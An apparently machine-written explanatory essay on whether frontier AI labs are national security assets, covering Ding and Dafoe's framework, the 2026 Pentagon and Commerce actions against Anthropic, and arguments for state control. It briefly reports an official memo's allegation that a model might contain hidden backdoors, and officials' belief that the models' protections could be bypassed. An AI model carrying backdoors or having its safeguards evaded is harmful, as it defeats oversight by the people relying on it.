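# Frontier AI Labs as Strategic Assets: The National Security Case and the Problem of Judging It from Outside

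## What does it mean to call an AI lab a strategic asset?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most frontier labs are in the United States or China, where governments once treated them much like other software firms but increasingly treat them as a matter of national security. Officials and commentators often call the labs or their products "strategic assets". The phrase is loose enough to support anything from a software contract to a state takeover, so it helps to start with what a lab has that a state might want.

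Much of the asset is a set of files containing the model weights, a very large quantity of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it. A lab also needs data centers full of specialised chips, which it may own or rent from a cloud company. Its staff have know-how that is not fully written down, such as which methods failed, how to keep a long training run stable, and what to try next. A lab usually has unreleased models too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes such models as what adversaries most want to steal, and says that neither policymakers nor outside auditors can see their dangers.

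Security agencies are a state's intelligence services, defense ministries and cyber-defense bodies. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, the Pentagon runs the armed forces and buys what they use, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids or hospitals defend their systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does work like CISA's and already tracks frontier models. In March 2026 it reported that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, uses this finding to show why states now care who has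 access to these systems. Some bodies that act on security grounds are not security agencies. The Department of Commerce, for example, administers most American export controls, and in June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

AI labs and government agencies keep different kinds of secrets. A government restricts classified information by law to people who hold a clearance and have a need to know. An official who leaks it may go to prison, and only the government can lift the restriction. Proprietary information is what a company keeps private as a trade secret or under contract, and the company can publish it whenever it likes. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which invites developers to give the government early access to some new models, involves both kinds. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it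 ships* (2026), a model's cyber capability, as measured on a classified benchmark, triggers the review. To check a result, an outsider would need both the government's test and the company's model.

### A description, a legal status or a claim about policy

Someone who calls frontier AI a strategic asset may only be describing how people regard it. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) uses the phrase this way, saying that advanced AI has passed from commercial software to technologies "viewed as strategic national assets". That could be true even if the people who hold this view are mistaken.

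A legal status attaches duties to a defined thing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule creating an export-control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The rescission removed the legal status without changing the models' capabilities. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on another category, the "covered frontier model", which it leaves the administration to define.

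Most arguments about the labs depend on the claim that the state should support or control them more than it does ordinary firms. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) likens labs working toward artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs, and concludes that disclosure rules and after-the-fact oversight fall far short of what such sites need. Much of the argument depends on that comparison. Rival intelligence services may well target the labs, which is a good reason for better security but a weaker reason to run a lab like a nuclear site, since hostile services also target banks and telephone companies. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) consider oil a better comparison than nuclear technology for chips and AI, because private companies dominate the industry, states compete over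 it and its supply chains are vulnerable. The choice matters because people who compare AI to reactors will expect guarded sites and licences, while those who compare it to oil will expect private producers and a government that worries about supply.

### The company, the weights, the chips or the people

It also matters what the speaker counts as the asset. If it is the company, the state should worry about the company's solvency and ownership. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the labs commercially fragile because investment and borrowing far exceed earnings, but they expect another firm would buy a lab that failed. The weights, the data centers and many of the staff could then outlast the company, which suggests that the value lies more in them than in the company itself.

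Model weights need protection because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. The suitable protections are network security, staff vetting and limits on where copies may go. These don't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chips, by contrast, are physical, scarce and slow to make, and a state can stop them at a border. The United States started with chips, tightening controls in October 2022 on exports of advanced semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

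People can resign and emigrate, so a government that wants them has to attract them. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Controlling a product at the border also does little once enough people elsewhere know how to make it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic journals and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the restrictions.

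A measure that protects one of these assets can damage another. On 12 June 2026, to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of foreign hands, the Commerce Department told the company to obtain a licence before providing them to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Earlier controls had applied to chips and model weights, but this one applied to the use of a running model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The directive also covered foreign nationals working legally in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, on whom the lab partly depends to develop its next model. The department exempted those employees on 26 June.

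### Ding and Dafoe's formula

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, both political scientists, wrote *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) because they found the whole conversation muddled. People who want money or attention from the top of government reach for the word "strategic", they argue, and the usual rules of thumb, such as treating every important or high-tech good as strategic, pick out the wrong things. Their own account is a theory of which assets warrant attention at the highest levels of the state. It takes the form of a product:

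strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry between states

Importance is how much the asset matters to a country's economic or military power. Externality is how much its benefits and harms fall on people outside the transaction. When they do, companies or single military organizations acting for their own reasons will supply too little of the asset or guard it too poorly. Rivalry between states is how much those outside effects help one country relative to another. (Ding and Dafoe call this factor "nationalization", a word better kept for a state's takeover of a company.) The theory is about important rivalrous externalities, which are important benefits or harms that fall on outsiders and favor one state over another.

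Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores close to zero on any one of them gets a low result, however high the other two are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each factor runs from 0 to 1. An asset that scores 0.9 for importance, 0.9 for externality and 0.05 for rivalry comes out at about 0.04, while one that scores 0.5 on all three comes out at 0.125, about three times as high. Adding the factors would reverse the order, with 1.85 for the first asset and 1.5 for the second.

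A good can be important without being strategic. Bread is essential, but where many farms and bakeries compete, the market supplies it without the defense ministry's involvement, so the externality is small. A discovery about how to prevent an infectious disease is important and has very large externalities, since people who never paid for the research stay healthy. But if every country can use the discovery, it gives none of them an edge, so the rivalry factor is close to zero. The discovery may still deserve a great deal of public money for its health benefits, but calling it strategic would confuse the argument for funding it.

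### Three ways for an asset to become strategic

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three ways an important asset can acquire rivalrous externalities, which they call the cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics.

Aircraft engines illustrate the cumulative logic. A new engine requires enormous spending before the first sale, and each generation builds on what the maker learned from the previous one. The world market has room for only a few makers. A country that loses its own maker therefore also loses the accumulated experience, and would find it very expensive to re-enter the market. A private investor deciding whether to fund the next engine considers the return to the firm, but has no reason to consider what the country would lose by dropping out for a generation.

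Railroads illustrate the infrastructure logic. Their benefits spread too widely for anyone to collect them all. A line raises the value of farms and mines along its route, lets factories sell to distant towns and moves troops in wartime. The railroad company can charge for tickets and freight but not for most of these benefits, so it may build less track than the country could use. Because track stays in place, the gains go mainly to the country that has it.

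Nitrates illustrate the dependency logic. Before the First World War, farmers needed them for fertilizer and armies needed them for explosives, and the natural supply came overwhelmingly from Chile. Each German buyer had good reason to choose the cheapest source, but together they left Germany exposed to a naval blockade, a risk that the price did not reflect. Dependency can also push the dependent states to act. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might deny its GPS signal in a crisis led Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally for decades, to build or revive their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

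Oil fits all three logics. Capital and long experience give companies an advantage in finding and refining it, nearly every industry and every modern army has run on it, and its supply comes from a limited number of places that a war or an embargo can cut off. Ding and Dafoe find the same combination in computer chips. The distinction between the logics matters in practice even where they overlap, because stockpiles and second suppliers reduce a dependency but don't keep an engine maker in business or bring a new technology into use across an economy.

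### What Washington got wrong about Japan

Ding and Dafoe apply their framework to the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, when Japanese firms were taking markets from American ones and Washington was debating which industries the country had to keep. They conclude that much of the labelling of industries as strategic was too broad. Politicians and analysts used the trade balance in "high-tech" goods to measure strategic standing, but that total combines products whose loss would have weakened the whole economy with products whose loss would have hurt mainly their makers. The entire machine tool industry, which makes the machines that cut and shape metal parts, was labelled strategic. Arms factories clearly needed these machines, but that establishes only their importance. It doesn't show whether American buyers were neglecting some wider national interest, or whether a rival could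 have exploited American reliance on imports.

Meanwhile, some assets with a better claim to being strategic went unnoticed. Avtex made rayon, a textile fiber few people would consider an advanced technology. Its plant was also the source of a special rayon that the American missile and space programs needed for rocket motors, and they had no ready substitute. The government realized this only when the plant was about to close, and a hurried deal kept it open at the time. The government could have found Avtex by looking for single suppliers, but not by looking for high technology.

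Software was a bigger omission. The alarm in Washington centered on hardware, where Japan was gaining, while software was spreading into almost every branch of the economy. A government following the infrastructure logic should look for that kind of spread.

Ding and Dafoe offer the framework as a vocabulary that can make disputes about strategic assets more productive, but they do not claim that it resolves them. They use the Japanese case to illustrate the theory, not to test it. They also chose their examples some thirty years later, when they knew how the rivalry had turned out, and it was much easier to pick out software in 2020 than in 1987. There is also no unit for measuring an externality or a rivalry, so two officials could accept the formula, score the same asset differently and still disagree, although they would at least know which factor they disagreed about.

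Ding and Dafoe also warn against going straight from the label to industrial policy, meaning subsidies or protection for chosen industries. A high score means that companies and individual agencies will probably not manage the asset well on their own. The formula has no term for whether the government would manage it better.

### Six roles for the state

A government that decides a lab, or something inside it, deserves this kind of attention must still choose what to do. It can take any of six roles, or several at once.

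- A customer buys the lab's models or services, as a defense ministry buys other software. Its influence comes from the contract, and the lab can in principle decline the business.
- A protector helps the lab to keep thieves and saboteurs out. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer the companies physical and other security protection.
- A gatekeeper decides who else may use the models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank, treats the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 as a possible first step toward bringing the whole industry under security rules.
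- A supervisor examines models and may set conditions on them. Under the order of 2 June 2026 developers can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it, in a framework that, as R&D World reports, is voluntary.
- A shareholder owns part of the company and gains when it does well, including from sales that the same government, as gatekeeper, might want to forbid. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals for shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) in Trump's second term, among them 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Asked why the government did not take shares in the frontier labs too, Trump answered "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.
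- An owner controls the company outright. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization of the developers as one way to a national AI project, beside a separate state project and a public-private partnership. In the interview that Stan describes, Trump ruled nationalization out. A state can still come to direct much of a lab's work through contracts, access rules and export controls while the shares stay in private hands, a gradual process that goes by the name of soft nationalization.

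## How do governments treat frontier labs today?

The US government has dealt with frontier labs in several of these roles since 2025, mostly under laws Congress wrote for other industries. In 2026 the Trump administration used, or threatened to use, powers meant for steelmakers, untrustworthy hardware suppliers and exporters of sensitive goods against Anthropic, an American software company. Anthropic took part of the dispute to court, so the public record shows in unusual detail what officials demanded and why.

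### The Pentagon as a customer

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. In July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

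Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because once the Pentagon had the model running, the company could not see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

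When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment in fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

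Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later testified in writing that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for an exception to either limit. If he understood them correctly, his worry was reasonable, since officers can't pause an operation while a supplier decides. But it was mainly a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch away from Claude.

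### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

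Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* traces the act's use from steel and ships to aluminum and titanium, then to medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and, most recently, to strategic minerals. In most of these cases the government redirected physical goods, usually by making it profitable for companies to supply them.

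It's unclear how the act would apply to a usage policy. Hegseth could have tried to order Anthropic to deliver its existing model on the Pentagon's terms. That would have removed the contractual limits but left any refusals trained into the model. To remove those, the company would have had to train a different model, and jhallard, a former frontier lab engineer who disclaims legal expertise, doubts that the act clearly allows the government to compel a new product. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no judge considered either demand under the act.

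The threat later mattered in court. A company can't easily be both so essential that the government must conscript its product and so dangerous that it must remove it. The California court treated the combination of these two positions as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

### Two designations under two laws

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used his social media platform to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

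The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and relied on two statutes. One is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress enacted after worrying in 2010 that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Before doing so he must:

- consult procurement officials, with a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary;
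- find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available;
- notify the relevant committees of Congress.

Section 3252 does not let Hegseth bar a company from working with other agencies or tell contractors to sever unrelated business ties, so his announcement would have exceeded the statute even if Anthropic had been a genuine risk.

The evidence for that risk was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. In the lawsuit, Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models and that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence. It conceded that Claude was no riskier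 than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after the designation. On 4 March, the day after it, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports the court cites, the NSA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misapplied section 3252. The court rejected a claim that the president had usurped Congress's powers, and it accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

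The Pentagon fared better under the other statute, section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenges to that designation and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the outcome largely to differences in wording.

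| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Hostile motive | Needed | Not needed, in the D.C. Circuit's view |
| Ruling | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. This is consistent with the California finding that Anthropic had no control over Claude once it was running, because Anthropic still decides how to train the next model. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

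In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the verbs beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under a broader reading, the government could label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike. The National Law Review piece argues that the majority's definition could also cover a software provider that can suspend a customer for not paying or send out updates. Since all AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, the majority's reading would in principle reach every frontier lab that sells to the government.

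The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The California court read officials' own words as showing that they wanted to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the government's actions, because the Pentagon had kept buying from the company through years of that advocacy and broke with it only over the contract. The events give some support to both views. The Pentagon demanded the new clause in fall 2025, before the public quarrel, which suggests that the contract caused the break. But a disagreement over two contract terms does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

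Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

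For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit was largely unpersuaded by claims of harm, noting that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the same court refused in April to suspend the designation during the case, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

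### The June 2026 access order

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 require a license. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complained that officials did not specify their national security concern. The company believed officials thought they had learned of a way to bypass the models' protections. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

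Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department informs one company that a particular export now needs a license. As Lawfare explains, these letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would require. The department sends them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

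Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review, the license requirement falls under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a less authoritative source, cites section 744.22(b) of those rules and a provision of the act on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5* summarizes the stated reason as an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

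That ground differs from the one Anthropic thought it had been given. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* points out that Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in the letter. The two concerns could be connected, since a foreign intelligence service might get around a model's protections and use it for hacking, but Lutnick did not connect them. He also applied the requirement to every foreign person, whether or not they had ties to an intelligence service.

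The legal dispute is over whether a provider exports anything when someone in Paris sends Claude a question, since the weights stay in the data center and only the answer crosses the border. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this as an open question. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law. House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June also considered it a significant new application, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The government's position has some basis, because answers from a capable model can include technical knowledge that the rules would control if an engineer sent it by email. Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, found the likely legal framework at least plausible on its face, and contrasted it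 with the "legally dubious" supply chain designation.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. The 26 June exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees also covered a list of named organizations and their foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls altogether. That ended the suspension, but Spencer Fane's lawyers had good reason to use the word "ceasefire", because the legal question remains unanswered and the department could send a similar letter to another lab at any time.

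### Supervision and coordination

American supervision of frontier models depends mostly on developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the government's testing center and part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it tests models for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It has also evaluated models that Chinese labs released openly. CAISI has no general legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

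President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of October 2024, made this institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing. It also told intelligence agencies to help protect American developers from foreign spying. It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and told officials to review everything done under it, which would include the memorandum, but he did not revoke the memorandum by name. A president can also replace such a memorandum with an unpublished one, so the lack of a public revocation would not prove that agencies still follow it.

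In October 2026 Trump put an intelligence official in charge of AI policy across the government. He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
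- Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations, among others. Trump announced the group days after AI executives had signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves.

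Clayton's appointment brings AI policy closer to the intelligence services, though he is a former Wall Street lawyer and Securities and Exchange Commission chair who became intelligence director only in July. *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A coordinator who sees delay as the main danger may well use the force more to speed up the labs than to check them. Trump described the force as a coordinating body and did not announce any new power over the companies.

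The Justice Department has prosecutors and investigators who do have such powers. It set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), written by a law firm, the task force will:

- organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep investigations by different offices from colliding;
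- recommend priorities for enforcement;
- deal with Clayton's force and other agencies;
- take over an earlier task force that challenged state AI laws;
- write guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance, and advise on legislation.

The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general lead the task force, whose members include officials from the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division. When the task force asks, department offices are to notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. Lawyers at the firm Bracewell see no separate requirement that the task force approve these actions, but they expect the notification step to slow cases down.

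This task force could help the labs, but it could also investigate them. It is meant to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI, which would include pursuing people who steal from a lab. Federal prosecutors in New York were already doing related work in March 2026, when they unsealed charges against three people accused of conspiring to divert advanced servers to China. But the memorandum also covers corporate fraud and other unlawful conduct, so a lab could itself become a target.

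### Talks about a government stake

The US government owns shares in Intel but has no announced stake in OpenAI. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, presented as a way for citizens to share in the gains from AI. This account is second-hand, and such talks often end without a deal.

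If OpenAI gave the government a stake voluntarily, the government would need an agreement with the company but not the power to compel it. The Intel deal is only a partial precedent, because the government received those shares largely in return for grants it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidizing chip factories. With OpenAI, the government would have to decide what, if anything, to give in return. Kalash proposes that an independent public fund hold any such shares, with few or no votes, so that the officials who buy from a lab or regulate it do not also manage the investment.

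### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It tests frontier models, some of them before release, and publishes part of what it finds. Like CAISI, it depends on agreements with the developers and can't compel them to hand over a model. The government does have compulsory powers over ownership under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers to notify it of certain acquisitions of AI companies and allows ministers to block a deal or impose conditions. Kalash notes that Britain has also classed data centers as critical national infrastructure.

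Chinese law gives the state more direct control. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A 2017 law obliges organizations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. China also restricts exports of some AI technologies and appears to be trying to keep its AI experts at home, whereas Washington has mostly tried to keep foreigners away from American models. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. Other press reports that spring described employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek having to hand in their passports. These reports relied largely on unnamed sources,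 so it's hard to tell how widely such limits apply or whether they come from written rules.

The European Union has the most detailed public rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations poses a systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore compel an American lab to submit a model for evaluation, which CAISI cannot do in the United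 States. The act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of the member states.

### Which roles are established

The US government is an established customer of frontier labs, and even the California court accepted that the Pentagon can stop buying from a lab it dislikes. The D.C. Circuit's next decision will determine whether it can also label that lab a security risk. The government has shown that it can act as a gatekeeper at a few hours' notice, but its legal basis for controlling the use of a model remains untested. It has working institutions to supervise labs, but companies mostly grant them access voluntarily, whereas the EU and China have made important duties compulsory. To protect labs, it has prosecutors and an old presidential instruction whose standing is uncertain. So far, the government has reportedly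 only discussed taking a stake in OpenAI, and Trump has ruled out full ownership of the labs.

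## What is the case for a larger role for security agencies?

Advocates of a larger role worry mainly that a rival state may get ahead, that the models may be dangerous in themselves, and that the armed forces may come to depend on companies they cannot command. Politicians often voice all three worries at once. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), one speaker called AI "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century", then demanded American leadership, protection for the technology and airtight export controls. But fear of China and fear of hacking tools require different remedies, and the three arguments have different weak points.

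### The first-mover argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.
2. The state that leads on superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
3. The advantage lasts, even if the lead is only a matter of months.
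4. Private companies can't protect such a lead or use it responsibly on their own.
5. Therefore the government has to take charge of the work.

In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on the last step, Aschenbrenner predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He does not insist on state ownership, so Dubach goes too far in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in saying that Aschenbrenner calls for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history.

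Aschenbrenner's reasons go beyond the race with China. He doesn't want a chief executive to hold the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. He also puts more trust in the courts, laws and military norms that have restrained American governments for two centuries than in the labs' own governance, which he says collapsed in its first test.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim, that the government will step in whether people like it or not, descriptive. By October 2026 his forecast had come true only in part. An intelligence chief was coordinating AI policy, but the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated the trillions he expected for chips and power. Even a correct forecast would not show that the government should step in. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake in how investors see AI, since he runs a hedge fund that Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion.

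The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the plan included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center firms and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for filling orders. Such support for companies would have fitted the political mood. Axios (2025) noted that politicians in both parties were eager to outcompete China while planning little regulation of the industry.

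The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck" in emerging technologies in general. On AI, its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) gave the United States the lead in most categories, with China advancing rapidly and showing some ability to innovate around export controls. This is a weaker reason for a crash program than the Manhattan Project's founders had, because they feared that Germany was ahead.

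The Trump administration has since expressed the same worry but has not taken up the project. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Hegseth declared in his January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, although The Cipher Brief complains that the budget did not reflect this.

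Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". His reason, Khaleej Times reports, is that falling behind increases the risks from adversaries and that being first would leave the United States better able to address them. This makes sense for an attack by a foreign power with better AI, but less sense for accidents and loss of control, which can start in the leading country's own labs. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified to Congress in June 2025, warned of an existential crisis if *any* nation developed superintelligence in present conditions, though he thought it would be worse if a hostile nation did. He proposed a strategy of "protect, promote, and prepare", in which speed is at most one part (Beall, 2025).

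The weakest premise is that the advantage will last. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe expect advanced militaries to have trouble keeping a first-mover advantage in uses that build directly on open civilian research, such as recognizing objects in reconnaissance images or planning supplies. They think a lasting lead is more plausible in advanced weapons, where engineers have to fit AI into a complex system.

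Their account of radar also suggests that a country can lead in research and still lose the benefit through poor organization. Germany had more advanced radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy did not share what it knew with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to meet them. Britain had meanwhile built its less advanced radar into a working air defense system.

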